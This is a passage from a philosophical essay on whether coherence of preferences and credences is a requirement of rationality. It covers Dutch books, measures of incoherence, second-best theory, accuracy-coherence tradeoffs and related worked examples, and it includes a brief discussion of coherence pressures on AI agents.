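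A better response considers the reasons for and against the combination. In the costly week, the lost $6 is a reason against using $35 for the chore and $25 for the overtime, although each price is acceptable on its own. In the quiet week, there is no such reason. So Kolodny can explain what is wrong with the costly week without appealing to coherence, and can deny that anything is wrong with the quiet one. Someone who disagrees about the quiet week has to say what is wrong with it, given that Nora has lost nothing and might have settled on either price. Perhaps the strongest reply is that she can't explain why one hour should be worth more than another she considers just like it. But she also couldn't explain why she had settled on exactly $35, and nobody thinks she has to.

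Daoust gives a different reason to doubt that coherence and ordinary reasons are separate. He draws on the philosopher Susan Haack, who compared justifying beliefs to solving a crossword. A good answer has to fit both its clue and the letters it shares with other answers. When two words fit the clue equally well, the shared letters can settle which to write in. This comparison helps less with Nora's valuations than with beliefs. A crossword has a correct solution, so the fit among answers is evidence that they are right. By assumption, no price between $20 and $40 is uniquely correct for Nora, so a match between her Monday and Tuesday prices would not be evidence for either.

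Philosophers still disagree about whether there are reasons to be rational. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* argues that there are, but its opening discussion describes the opposite view as increasingly popular and Broome, who once rejected that view, as close to accepting it. In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, Way distinguishes the question of whether there is a reason to be rational from the prior question of whether rationality has the kind of authority that morality and prudence have and etiquette lacks. If we found no reason for Nora to comply, that would answer the prior question only with further assumptions about how reasons and authority are connected.

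### Rationality at a single time

Brian Hedden's time-slice view applies requirements of rationality to a person at each time separately, and her earlier choices matter only as part of her present situation. Hedden denies that a loss over time makes someone irrational merely because it was avoidable. If Nora's price had simply fallen overnight, then on his view she would have been rational on both Monday and Tuesday, and the $6 she lost would be no more evidence of a mistake than the $3 that the husband and wife lost by trading tickets separately.

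Foresight would not necessarily save her. Suppose she knows on Monday that she will accept the overtime whatever she does now. She should still pay the neighbour, because $33 gets her an hour she values at $35. It would help if she could bind herself in advance to refuse the overtime. If she could do so at no cost, she should do it on Monday, because $27 is then too little for an hour of her time. On the time-slice view, binding herself this way is one decision-maker restricting another. If she has both prices at once, the conflict exists at a single time, so the time-slice view does not excuse it.

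Thoma takes the time-slice worry seriously and discusses a case of Broome's where the worry is more persuasive. God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham can't compare obedience with his son's life, so suppose that either choice is permissible. He starts up the mountain and turns back halfway. He has now damaged his son's trust for nothing, and he could have kept it by staying at home. Yet each of his choices was permissible when he made it.

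In response, Thoma mentions philosophers who think that an action can be irrational because of the series it belongs to. She adds that Abraham seems less rational if he keeps going up and down. Nora's case is similar, since accepting the same two offers every week for a year would cost her $312. On the time-slice view, repetition doesn't make rational choices irrational, which may be a reason to doubt the view. If Nora desired stability, the disagreement would disappear, because she would still have that desire on Tuesday, and even Hedden can say that she should consider her present desires.

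### What avoiding losses leaves open

Keeping to a single price protects Nora from losses like the one in the costly week, but any single price would do that, even $1 or $1,000. The limits of $20 and $40 come only from what is reasonable for her. Daoust (2020) finds a comparable gap in arguments about the accuracy of beliefs. He concludes that these arguments show that people ought not to be inconsistent, but that showing people ought to be consistent requires a disputed assumption about how reasons against something relate to reasons for it.

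In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more broadly against choosing norms of rationality by asking which of them "win". They agree that people should avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that are certain to be worse than another. But Dutch books, representation theorems and complete class theorems show at most that people who avoid dominated strategies behave as if they had some probabilities and utilities, without settling which.

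A person could even use a range of credences instead of precise probabilities. She could exclude any plan that is worse than an alternative on every credence in the range, then choose among the rest by some other principle, such as preferring the plan with the best worst case or the one that violates the fewest moral rules. If she also considers how her plans looked from her earlier point of view, she can avoid sure losses just as a standard expected utility maximizer can.

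Clifton and DiGiovanni consider other things that "winning" could mean and find the same problem. Some methods are certain to do well in the long run, but only with unlimited opportunities to learn from mistakes, which people don't have when a mistake could be permanent. A method's past success is evidence about the future only if similar causes will be at work, and judging that requires beliefs that past success can't fully justify. Rejecting a theory because its recommendations seem wrong doesn't measure results. They conclude that people also need principles accepted on other grounds, such as giving more credence to simpler hypotheses.

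One reader of the essay doubted that anyone believes that avoiding dominated strategies settles what to do. The essay's argument still matters as a reply to those who argue that, because sure losses are bad, agents should have precise probabilities. Another reader objected that "winning" might be broad enough to include fitting the evidence and taking advice. But that would concede the essay's main point, because one would need to know what counts as good evidence or advice before one could tell who was winning.

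A more serious objection is that a rule against dominated plans may exclude more than it appears to, as with the person who could refuse either of two bets but could not plan to refuse both. In a version of one reader's example, a donor will give a cause $1,000 if his adviser says nothing, $2,000 if she recommends it, and nothing if she advises against it. The adviser can't tell whether the cause does good or harm. She is about to read a report that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Let v be the value of a $1,000 donation before she reads it, v + d its value if the report is favourable, and v − d its value if it isn't, with d positive. Saying nothing has an expected value of v. Following the report has an expected value of

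½ × 2(v + d) + ½ × 0 = v + d

Following the report is therefore better by d, whatever v is, even though she has no idea whether v is positive. But this argument needs a precise probability that the report will be favourable. It also assumes that she will read the report anyway, so it doesn't show that research is better than doing something else. The argument narrows the range of acceptable plans, but it doesn't refute Clifton and DiGiovanni's main claim, since people with very different values for v can all follow the report.

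An agent who recalculates her plan at every step, using only her present range of credences, could still choose a series of actions that was dominated from her earlier point of view. To prevent this, she also has to rule out any such series. She has reason to do that only if rationality makes demands on her over time, which Hedden would deny.

### The standard each position has in view

The positions differ in what they imply about Nora's two weeks and in the standard of rationality that they take coherence to serve.

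| Position | Costly week | Quiet week | Standard served by coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoma | Irrational, though refusing the overtime once would be enough | Irrational only if she wants stable dispositions | Instrumental rationality, with basic desires as the measure |
| Broome and Worsnip | Incoherent if she has both prices at once | Incoherent if she has both prices at once | Structural rationality |
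| Kolodny | The lost $6 is a reason against the combination | Nothing wrong | None of its own; the reasons that count are those bearing on what she has most reason to do |
| Hedden | Nothing wrong if her price fell overnight | Nothing wrong if her price fell overnight | Instrumental and structural rationality at a single time |
| Clifton and DiGiovanni | Dominated | Not dominated | A minimal part of instrumental rationality, which other principles must supplement |

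## Whether becoming partly more coherent is an improvement

Money pumps and Dutch books reveal a fault in anyone who is less than fully coherent, but they don't show that removing only some of the conflicts among her preferences or beliefs is an improvement. Full coherence is out of reach, so most people can only hope to become more coherent. To tell whether that helps, we need a way to measure incoherence and a reason to think that a lower score is better.

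### Measures of incoherence

De Finetti only divided credences into coherent and incoherent ones. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, rank incoherent credences by how much a bookmaker can be sure of winning from someone who holds them. The bookmaker can double this amount by doubling every bet, so they divide it by the size of the bets and choose the bets that make this rate as high as possible.

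One of their examples has the same credences as the woman who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. If she buys a bet on each, her guaranteed loss is

0.6 × (smaller stake) − 0.4 × (larger stake)

as long as this is positive. If one stake is at least 1.5 times the other, she is no longer certain to lose. The bookmaker gets the highest rate by making the stakes equal. With $1 on each she loses $0.20, and the rate depends on how one measures the size of the bets.

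| Measure of the bets' size | Amount | Rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both stakes added together | $2.00 | 0.10 |
| The larger stake | $1.00 | 0.20 |
| The most she could lose on each bet, added together | $1.20 | 0.17 |
| The most the bookmaker could lose on each bet, added together | $0.80 | 0.25 |

If she lowers both credences to 0.55, the guaranteed loss falls to $0.10, and the rates based on the stakes fall by half.

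How incoherent someone is depends on which of these measures we use. Someone who would pay more than $1 for a guaranteed $1 loses the most she could lose on that bet, so a rate based on her possible losses is 1 whether she would pay $1.01 or $2. A rate based on the stake rises from 0.01 to 1 between those prices. The measures also give different results when someone is incoherent on several subjects. Suppose the woman also has a credence of 0.6 that her train will be late and 0.6 that it won't. Four $1 bets now cost her $0.40 for certain. That is still 0.10 of the total stakes, but it is 0.40 of the largest stake, so adding a second conflict of the same size makes her more incoherent only if we divide by the largest stake.

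Another method measures how far her credences are from the nearest coherent ones. Coherent credences in rain and no rain add up to 1, and the nearest such pair to hers is 0.5 and 0.5. The squared distance from her credences to that pair is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and from 0.55 and 0.55 it is 0.005.

Schervish and colleagues also measure a conflict between separate decision problems. A statistician has one noisy measurement of a quantity that is either 0 or 1. She always tests the hypothesis that it is 0 at the 5% level, which means that she has a 5% chance of rejecting the hypothesis if it is true. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, her test is the best one for someone with a prior credence of 0.759 in the hypothesis. If the standard deviation is 2, it is the best one for someone with a prior credence of 0.668. Each test is defensible,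 but the precision of an instrument is no evidence about the quantity, so no single credence justifies both. The highest rate of incoherence, relative to the most she could lose by each exchange, is

(0.7586 − 0.6676) / (1 + 0.7586 − 0.6676) ≈ 0.083

She could remove the conflict by testing at about the 0.6% level with the noisier instrument, or at about the 12% level with the more precise one. Either change brings the rate down to 0, but the resulting policies are very different.

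### Which routes guarantee a gain

A person's credences can also improve by becoming more accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, the squared difference between a credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. The table shows the sum of the squared errors of the woman's two credences.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Guaranteed loss on $1 bets | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
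|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | None | 1.805 | 0.005 |

If she moves from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55, and then to 0.5 and 0.5, she becomes more accurate each time, whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.05 in rain and 0.95 in no rain are just as coherent as 0.5 and 0.5, but they more than triple her original error if it rains. Coherent credences are certain to be more accurate than her original ones only if they give rain a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51.

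De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, prove that some ways of becoming less incoherent always guarantee greater accuracy. Let c be a person's credences and c* the nearest coherent ones. She can move part of the way by adopting

(1 − λ) × c + λ × c*

with λ between 0 and 1. As λ increases, she becomes less incoherent and more accurate, however things turn out. The result requires a measure of inaccuracy by which people with coherent credences always expect their own credences to do best. It also requires the penalty for error to grow at a steady or rising rate as a credence moves away from the truth, and a measure of distance that matches the measure of inaccuracy. Squared error and squared distance meet these conditions.

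The woman's squared distance of 0.02 equals the improvement from 0.52 to 0.50. When the measures of distance and accuracy match, the distance to the nearest coherent credences always equals the largest gain in accuracy that a person could be certain of. A more incoherent person therefore passes up a larger guaranteed gain, but this doesn't show that her beliefs are worse overall. Someone with credences of 0.05 in rain and 0.95 in no rain passes up no guaranteed gain, yet she is much less accurate than the incoherent woman if it rains.

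### Degrees of rationality

Staffel bases her case for degrees of rationality on results of this kind. She looks for a benefit of full coherence, then for a way of measuring progress towards coherence on which each bit of progress brings more of that benefit. Two such benefits are accuracy and protection from Dutch books, and some routes towards coherence improve both at once.

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts the strategy but doubts that protection from Dutch books is a good measure of how well credences guide action. In his main example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but his credence is 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, while his evidence supports 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose he moves halfway towards either pair.

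| Joshua's credences | Heads | Tails | Guaranteed loss divided by total stakes | Expected error, given the coin's chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Halfway to the nearest coherent pair | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.545 |
| Halfway to the known chances | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

Both moves halve his exposure to Dutch books. Moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 is certain to make him more accurate, whereas moving towards the chances raises his error to 0.89 if the coin lands heads. But Joshua knows that heads is unlikely, so he has good reason to take that risk.

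Moving to the nearest coherent credences makes Joshua harder to exploit, but it can also make him more likely to choose badly. Suppose one option is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and another is worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Given the chances, their expected values are 3.8 and 4.6, so the second option is better. Joshua's credence of 0.2 in heads favours the second option, but as he moves towards 0.5 in both heads and tails, his credence in heads passes 1/3 and starts to favour the first. His credence in tails would favour the second option only if it exceeded 2/3, which it never does on this route.

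Konek therefore proposes a different measure of practical value. For each choice between two options whose outcomes depend on whether a claim is true, he calculates how far the option that a credence recommends falls short of the one that is in fact best. He then averages these shortfalls over all such choices, weighting each choice, for instance, by how likely the person is to face it. By this measure too, any incoherent set of credences is certain to do worse than some coherent set. He argues that some first step towards coherence also always guarantees gains in both accuracy and practical value, provided that the measures of accuracy and practical value are similar enough. He defers a proper defence of that condition, and some pairs of widely used measures violate it.

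Babic (2021) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that people with incoherent credences can become more or less coherent by chance, which complicates the comparison further.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Barometer doesn't fall | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Her credence of 0.2 is too high by 0.1, so a bookmaker whose bets can't exceed $1 can be sure of winning $0.10 from her. She then looks at the barometer and updates in the usual Bayesian way, by dividing each credence in the relevant row by 0.5. If the barometer hasn't fallen, her credences in rain and no rain are 0.2 and 0.8, which are coherent. If it has, they are 0.8 and 0.4, and the bookmaker can be sure of winning $0.20. She follows the same procedure in both cases, so it seems odd to call her more rational in one than in the other.

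One could reply that she should use another procedure, since the Bayesian rule was designed for coherent credences. De Bona and Staffel's *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021) extends a Dutch book argument for the Bayesian rule to identify a property that updating plans should have even when a person starts out incoherent.

### Correcting a mistake or spreading it

The same difficulty arises when someone makes her preferences coherent over more decision problems. In an invented case, Petra can buy an hour of free time with each of three services: grocery delivery for $20, a faster train for $25, and a laundry service for $15. Given everything she cares about, an hour is worth $30 to her. She uses that figure for groceries and trains, but for laundry she still uses the $10 she settled on as a student. She therefore pays $45 for the delivery and the train and does her own laundry. This is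 a dominated choice, because the delivery and the laundry service would have given her the same two hours for $35.

| Price she uses for groceries, train and laundry | Hours bought | Cost | Avoidable waste | Value of the hours minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30, $30, $10 (at first) | 2 | $45 | $10 | $15 |
| $30, $10, $10 | 1 | $20 | $5 | $10 |
| $10, $10, $10 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $23.33 for all, the average | 2 | $35 | $0 | $25 |
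| $30, $30, $30 | 3 | $60 | $0 | $30 |

The waste column shows how much Petra could have saved while buying the same number of hours. She can get rid of the waste by correcting the laundry price or by applying that price to everything. If she spreads the mistake to the train and then to groceries, her waste falls from $10 to $5 and then to nothing. Her choices are then no longer dominated, since she spends no money and gains no time, but she is $15 worse off than when she was incoherent.

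Coherence across more decision problems is therefore not always an improvement, because using one price in more decisions helps only if the price is a good one. For choices like Petra's, some coherent alternative is always at least as good in every respect, but many other coherent alternatives are worse.

More decisions can still help her find a good price. If she has one wrong figure of $10 and n sound figures of $30, their average is

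30 − 20 / (n + 1)

With three decisions the average is $23.33, and with a hundred it is $29.80. But if Petra uses $10 in 99 decisions and $30 in only one, the average is $10.20, and adopting it replaces the only price she had right. So averaging over more decisions works when most of her judgments are sound and her mistakes don't share a cause. Comparing decisions is also useful without averaging. If Petra had thought only about laundry, she would have had no sign that anything was wrong with $10. She can't tell from the conflict which price to change, but it gives her a reason to look again at both.

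### The theory of the second best

Economists discuss a similar problem in the theory of the second best, which comes from Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. When one of the conditions for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions may not be the best option. Suppose Petra can't change her $10 price for laundry. Ideally, all her prices would be right and they would all be the same. She can still make them the same by using $10 throughout, but her best remaining option is to keep $30 for groceries and trains, which leaves her prices incoherent.

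Lipsey and Lancaster's own result is more specific. According to the blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, it applies when several valuable quantities trade off against each other and their contributions can't be separated. If the ideal ratio between two of them is unattainable, one shouldn't aim for the ideal ratio between any of them. Petra's purchases are separable because their values add up, so correcting one price never makes her worse off, even if her other prices are still wrong.

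Mistakes about quantities that are multiplied together have a different effect. Suppose a traveller's evidence supports a 0.2 chance that he will miss a connection, which would cost him $100. When he buys his ticket, he uses a credence of 0.1 but assumes a cost of $200.

| Credence he uses | Cost he imagines | Most he would pay for protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $200 | $20 |
| 0.2 | $200 | $40 |
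| 0.1 | $100 | $10 |
| 0.2 | $100 | $20 |

His two mistakes cancel out, so he pays at most the $20 that protection is worth. Suppose he uses the correct credence of 0.2 when he decides whether to warn his host that he might be late. If he notices the conflict and adopts 0.2 for the ticket as well, his credences become coherent and correct, but he will pay up to $40 for protection worth $20. The change doesn't help him unless he also corrects his figure for the cost.

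The essay *The Epistemology of Second Best* draws the general lesson that when an ideal won't be fully reached, it is unclear whether moving partway towards it makes things better or worse. This lesson can be overstated. As the blog post points out, Lipsey and Lancaster's result doesn't show that the best attainable state has nothing in common with the ideal one, and David Wiens has shown that this stronger claim is false. In *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, Wiens (2019) argues that the theory of second best matters for choosing normative principles as well as for putting them into practice.

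In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, Daoust argues that problems of this kind arise for Bayesian beliefs in some circumstances, under a specific interpretation of "approximating an ideal". The interpretation matters for the woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, who is certain to become more accurate if approximating coherence means moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences, but might not if it means lowering her guaranteed loss in any way she likes.

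### Whether incoherent agents have reason to reform

Agents may tend to become more coherent even if that isn't always an improvement. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that they are under pressure to become so. She is replying to Rohin Shah, who argued that advanced AI systems could be coherent without pursuing goals in any recognizable way, because any behaviour maximizes utility under some description of the outcomes.

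Grace answers that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, not on whether an observer could invent preferences to fit its behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree on where to go. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle their disagreement.

Her example of an incoherent AI system is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $1 a week more than at the start and can use the gym only in the evenings. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has an incentive to weigh them more consistently. Its makers also have an incentive to redesign it, and more coherent systems may outcompete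 it.

Grace expects agents to stay fairly close to where they started as they become more coherent. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve rather than develop a strange new desire. It will then waste less and pursue its aims more forcefully. She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because the strength of the pressure toward coherence is unknown and people are still incoherent about Allais's lotteries. That pressure also comes from waste, as Petra's did, so settling on ten or fifteen would relieve it equally well.

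In a footnote, she adds that it isn't clear to her whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights. A loss by one of its preferences may be a gain, or no loss, by others. Suppose a woman finds an apple exactly as good as $1 and also exactly as good as $2. She sells two apples for $1 each, then spends the $2 on one apple. She now has one apple fewer and the same amount of money, but she was indifferent to every trade, so by her own rates she is no worse off. By combining such trades, she could reach almost any amount of apples and money without making a trade she considered bad. If we tell her to reform because she lost an apple, she can ask why that loss should outweigh the rates by which she lost nothing. By those rates, becoming less coherent would be as good as becoming more coherent.

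This challenge assumes that all her preferences have equal authority. Thoma's notion of basic desires suggests why they may not. If the woman wants apples and money, losing an apple without gaining money is worse for her whatever the exchange rate, and her rates were only attempts to balance these two desires. She therefore has reason to change the rates and keep the desires. These desires favour greater coherence, because a wider gap between her rates would let her lose apples even faster. But the challenge would remain unanswered for an agent who had only a cycle of preferences, with no underlying desires that made one position worse than another.

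## Where coherence and good outcomes come apart

Petra became more coherent when she extended her old laundry price to trains and groceries, but this left her worse off because the price was bad. A coherent person can also do badly because she has false beliefs or strange ends, and an incoherent person may be using the best method she can manage. Sometimes people even benefit from being incoherent. Whether such a case counts against coherence as a standard of rationality depends on what caused the mismatch between coherence and outcome.

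### Coherent beliefs that are false

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig compare two sets of credences about AIDS in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* A denier has a credence of 99% that HIV does not cause the disease and 1% that it does. A believer has a credence of 99.9% that HIV causes it and 1% that it doesn't. Only the denier is coherent, because the believer's credences add up to 100.9%.

| | HIV causes AIDS | HIV doesn't cause AIDS | Guaranteed loss on $1 bets | Squared error |
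|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denier | 0.01 | 0.99 | None | 1.9602 |
| Believer | 0.999 | 0.01 | $0.009 | 0.000101 |

A bookmaker could take about a cent from the believer. The denier's mistake is far more serious because it leads him to conclude that antiretroviral drugs don't help patients. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that some 330,000 South Africans died because Thabo Mbeki's government, which held a similar belief, did not start a treatment programme in time. Even the denier's own credences might not justify withholding treatment. A programme that would save 330,000 lives if HIV causes AIDS has an expected saving of 3,300 lives at a credence of only 1%.

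Someone who considers coherence necessary for rationality can accept all this. The denier obeys the laws of probability but ignores the evidence, like the person who is almost sure of rain under a clear sky. The believer would be even more accurate if she moved to the nearest coherent credences, 0.9945 and 0.0055, which would reduce her squared error to about 0.00006, so her accuracy doesn't come from her incoherence. The example does count against grading people by coherence alone, and Arkes and colleagues use it to criticize psychologists who call a judgment rational or irrational after checking it against a single formal rule.

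Arkes and colleagues would rather evaluate people by their success, such as how healthy they are or how accurate their judgments are. This works better for a method people use many times than for a single choice, since a gambler can win once by luck.

### Coherent preferences for strange ends

A person can also be right about all the facts and want something that seems absurd. Parfit (1995) describes an imaginary man with "Future Tuesday Indifference", who cares equally about every part of his future except future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt more, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is just a name in a calendar. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does.

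Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man's preferences on any one day can be perfectly coherent. If he gives a mild pain a utility of −1 and agony a utility of −100, he can multiply the figure by 0 for future Tuesdays and by 1 for all other days, then maximize expected utility as usual. Parfit considers him irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He compares this attitude with the common one of people who postpone an ordeal although they know that waiting will make it worse. Parfit thinks that the extra pain is a reason not to postpone the ordeal, and that the delay itself is no reason to postpone it.

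The man may still be incoherent over time. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Sharon Street's defence of him. On one reading of the case, his preferences change at midnight, so his earlier and later selves work against each other. Suppose a clinic charges $10 to move an operation. On Monday he pays to move it from Wednesday to Tuesday, although it will hurt more. On Tuesday morning he pays to move it back. He has spent $20 to end up with the original appointment, so someone who requires coherence over time can criticize him without saying anything about his ends. Hedden's time-slice view rules out even that criticism.

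Another of Parfit's imaginary men cares greatly about people who live less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone farther away. He gives generously after a fire within a mile and nothing after one a mile and a quarter away. His preferences never change, and a dealer would have no conflict to exploit. Parfit considers him irrational too, because the line at one mile is arbitrary.

Philosophers who follow David Hume reply that reason applies to the choice of means, not ends, so both men are odd but not irrational. Both would be irrational under Broome's principle that rational preferences must reflect some good or bad difference, but only once we have judged that the day of the week and an extra quarter of a mile make no such difference. The formal rules alone don't support that judgment. The two men are therefore a problem for the view that coherence is all there is to practical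 rationality, but not for the view that it is one requirement among several.

### A better method that produces a cycle

The believer in the AIDS example could have become more accurate by becoming coherent. David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that people with limited time and memory often cannot do this, because the methods that produce better judgments and decisions are also more likely to produce incoherent ones. In his main example, a buyer compares three cars, all with automatic transmission.

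| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

She could buy the cheapest car and consider safety only to break ties. This is called lexicographic choice, because a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. It never produces a cycle, but she would give up any amount of safety to save a dollar. A better method is to choose the safer car when two prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper one otherwise.

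To compare the methods, suppose each star is worth $600 to her.

| Choice | Buying the cheapest | Ignoring differences under $1,000 | What she should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | A, since the prices differ by $400 | A, which is $500 better |
| B or C | C | B, since the prices differ by $800 | B, which is $100 better |
| C or A | C | C, since the prices differ by $1,200 | A, which is $600 better |

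With the improved method, her choices form a cycle: she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Yet she makes only one mistake, costing her $600, whereas buying the cheapest car each time would lead to three, costing $1,200 in total. On these three choices, the improved method does better whenever a star is worth more than $400 to her. The method also gives an odd result when all three cars are for sale at once. She rejects A because it costs $1,200 more than C, then buys B because it is safer than C, although she would have bought A if C had not been for sale.

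A buyer who added $600 per star and subtracted the price would choose correctly every time, and her choices would never form a cycle. The improved method's advantage therefore doesn't come from its incoherence. The full calculation is easy enough with two features that she should probably do it, but with twenty it takes much more time and information. Thorstad doubts that bounded agents can remove the risk of incoherence without a lot more effort or less accuracy.

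Beliefs can form cycles for the same reason. Take-the-best is a popular method for judging which of two cities is larger. It goes through a list of clues, such as whether a city has an airport, and stops at the first one that favours either city. A more cautious method continues until one city is ahead by two clues. Thorstad tests this second method on three cities with the following scores, where a higher score suggests a larger city.

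| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A falls behind B on the second clue but is two ahead by the fifth. B falls behind C on the first clue but is two ahead by the fourth. C is two ahead of A after only two clues. The cautious method therefore ranks A above B and B above C, but also C above A, so at least one of its judgments must be false. Take-the-best ranks C above B and B above A, which is consistent. But if the true order from largest to smallest is A, B, C, take-the-best gets all three comparisons wrong, while the cautious method gets two right.

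### Where the trade-off comes from

The car example illustrates cognitive complexity, one of Thorstad's two sources of the trade-off. A person who can use more information has to choose what to consider each time, so she may judge the same car by its price in one comparison and by its safety in another. Complex methods also take effort, which she has to ration, so she thinks hard about an option one day and hardly at all the next. Thorstad cites researchers who find that people are often less coherent than animals, and that nobody has credibly documented incoherence in plants. A plant that always turns towards the light may be coherent because it can do so little.

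His other source is variety of strategies. No single shortcut works everywhere, so people do better with several, but two shortcuts may give different answers to the same question. In his example, a shopper compares two cereals carefully, picks Mighty Muesli over Good Granola, and then keeps buying it out of habit while the boxes shrink and the price rises over several months. Eventually she compares them again and switches to the granola, although neither cereal has changed since she bought the muesli the week before. A shopper who decided afresh every week by quality alone would never contradict herself this way, but she would still be buying the muesli, which is now the worse purchase.

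Thorstad rejects the objection that the first shopper has just changed her mind, because her tastes are the same and she need not have learned anything in the last week. A stronger objection is that buying the muesli out of habit may not have expressed a preference. If preferences are dispositions to choose, her preferences in the two weeks conflict. But if they are judgments, she may have made none the week before, and would then have been inattentive rather than incoherent.

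Thorstad also has to reconcile this trade-off with proofs, such as De Bona and Staffel's, that credences become more accurate as they move straight towards the nearest coherent ones. He answers that such proofs compare finished credences and leave out how people arrive at them. To make her judgments more coherent, the buyer has to change her method, and the new method may be less accurate overall. He therefore agrees with the economist Herbert Simon that a theory of rationality for limited agents should mainly assess procedures.

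The argument leaves the ideal for unlimited agents untouched. Someone with endless time could weigh every feature of every car, and Thorstad accepts that she should be coherent. His target is the claim that people should be as coherent as their limits allow, and he considers several replies to him:

- Maximal coherence could be a requirement of structural rationality only. But people might then deserve no criticism, or even deserve praise, for choosing a method that violates it.
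- Coherence could be what people ought to pursue at any cost. Its defenders would then have to say why anyone should be rational in this sense when she could have more accurate beliefs and make better decisions instead.
- Coherence could be one consideration to weigh against accuracy and the quality of decisions. This requires an account of how much it weighs, and some philosophers would give accuracy or good decisions absolute priority.
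- People could first choose a good kind of method and then apply it as coherently as possible. Thorstad is not opposed to this, though he doubts that coherence should have complete priority even at that stage.

The last reply leaves an important role for approximate coherence. Once the buyer notices her cycle, the extra comparison she avoided now takes little effort, so she has a reason to make it before she pays for a car. Thorstad's case also rests on examples, because he says that measuring the effect of different methods over a lifetime might be impossible in practice. He shows how the trade-off can arise, but not how much coherence a sensible person should give up.

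Some choices only appear incoherent, so they need no such defence. Arkes and colleagues retell the economist Amartya Sen's story about a polite dinner guest. When the fruit basket reaches him with one apple in it, he takes nothing, but he would have taken an apple if there had been two. He seems to violate the rule that adding an option should not make him choose something he previously rejected. But he is consistently following a policy of never taking the last piece. Taking the last apple is worse than taking one of two, so by Broome's standard the outcomes differ and his preferences don't conflict. The car buyer's preferences can't be explained this way, because car A is the same car whether she compares it with B or with C.

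### When checking takes too long

A person who tried to avoid all conflicts would first have to find them. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each, making 3,000 beliefs. The number of pairs among n beliefs is

n × (n − 1) / 2

which comes to 4,498,500 for n = 3,000. If she compared one pair every second for eight hours a day, she would need about 156 days. (Arkes and colleagues give a figure of over six years, which seems to be a slip.) Twice as many beliefs would take about four times as long.

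But comparing pairs is the easy part, since beliefs can be consistent in pairs and inconsistent together. The judgments about the three cities are an example, because any two of them could be true. Suppose the same woman is planning a party and has beliefs such as "Ann will come if Bob does or if Carol doesn't." To learn whether all these beliefs could be true at once, she could go through the possible guest lists. For 150 people there are

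2¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁵

of them, and each additional acquaintance doubles the number. A computer checking a billion lists a second would need more than 10²⁸ years. Clever methods are much faster on many problems of this kind, but nobody knows one that is fast on all of them. Arkes and colleagues cite proofs that reasoning with networks of probabilistic beliefs is at least as hard, even if one only wants an approximate answer.

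She could check only the beliefs that matter for a decision. Forty beliefs about two guests form 780 pairs, which she could compare in 13 minutes. Arkes and colleagues object that she would first have to go through all her beliefs to find the relevant ones. At one second per belief, that would take 50 minutes, which is much less time than comparing every pair of her beliefs but still a lot of work for deciding where two people should sit. She would also need some rule for when to stop.

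These numbers count equally against a duty to make all one's beliefs consistent and a duty to look for every inconsistency. They are no excuse for keeping a conflict one has already found. Full coherence could still be an ideal for her, as perfect play is for a chess player, but she couldn't use it to decide when to stop checking.

### Temptation

In other cases a person seems to do better by acting against her own preferences. Suppose Lena could go out on any of the five evenings before an exam. Each evening out costs her marks worth 2 to her. The fun is worth only 1 when she thinks about it on another day, but 3 on the evening itself. Every evening, she therefore prefers to go out:

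3 − 2 = 1

If she acts on this preference each time, she goes out five times. On Wednesday evening, she values that whole pattern at

3 + 4 × 1 − 5 × 2 = −3

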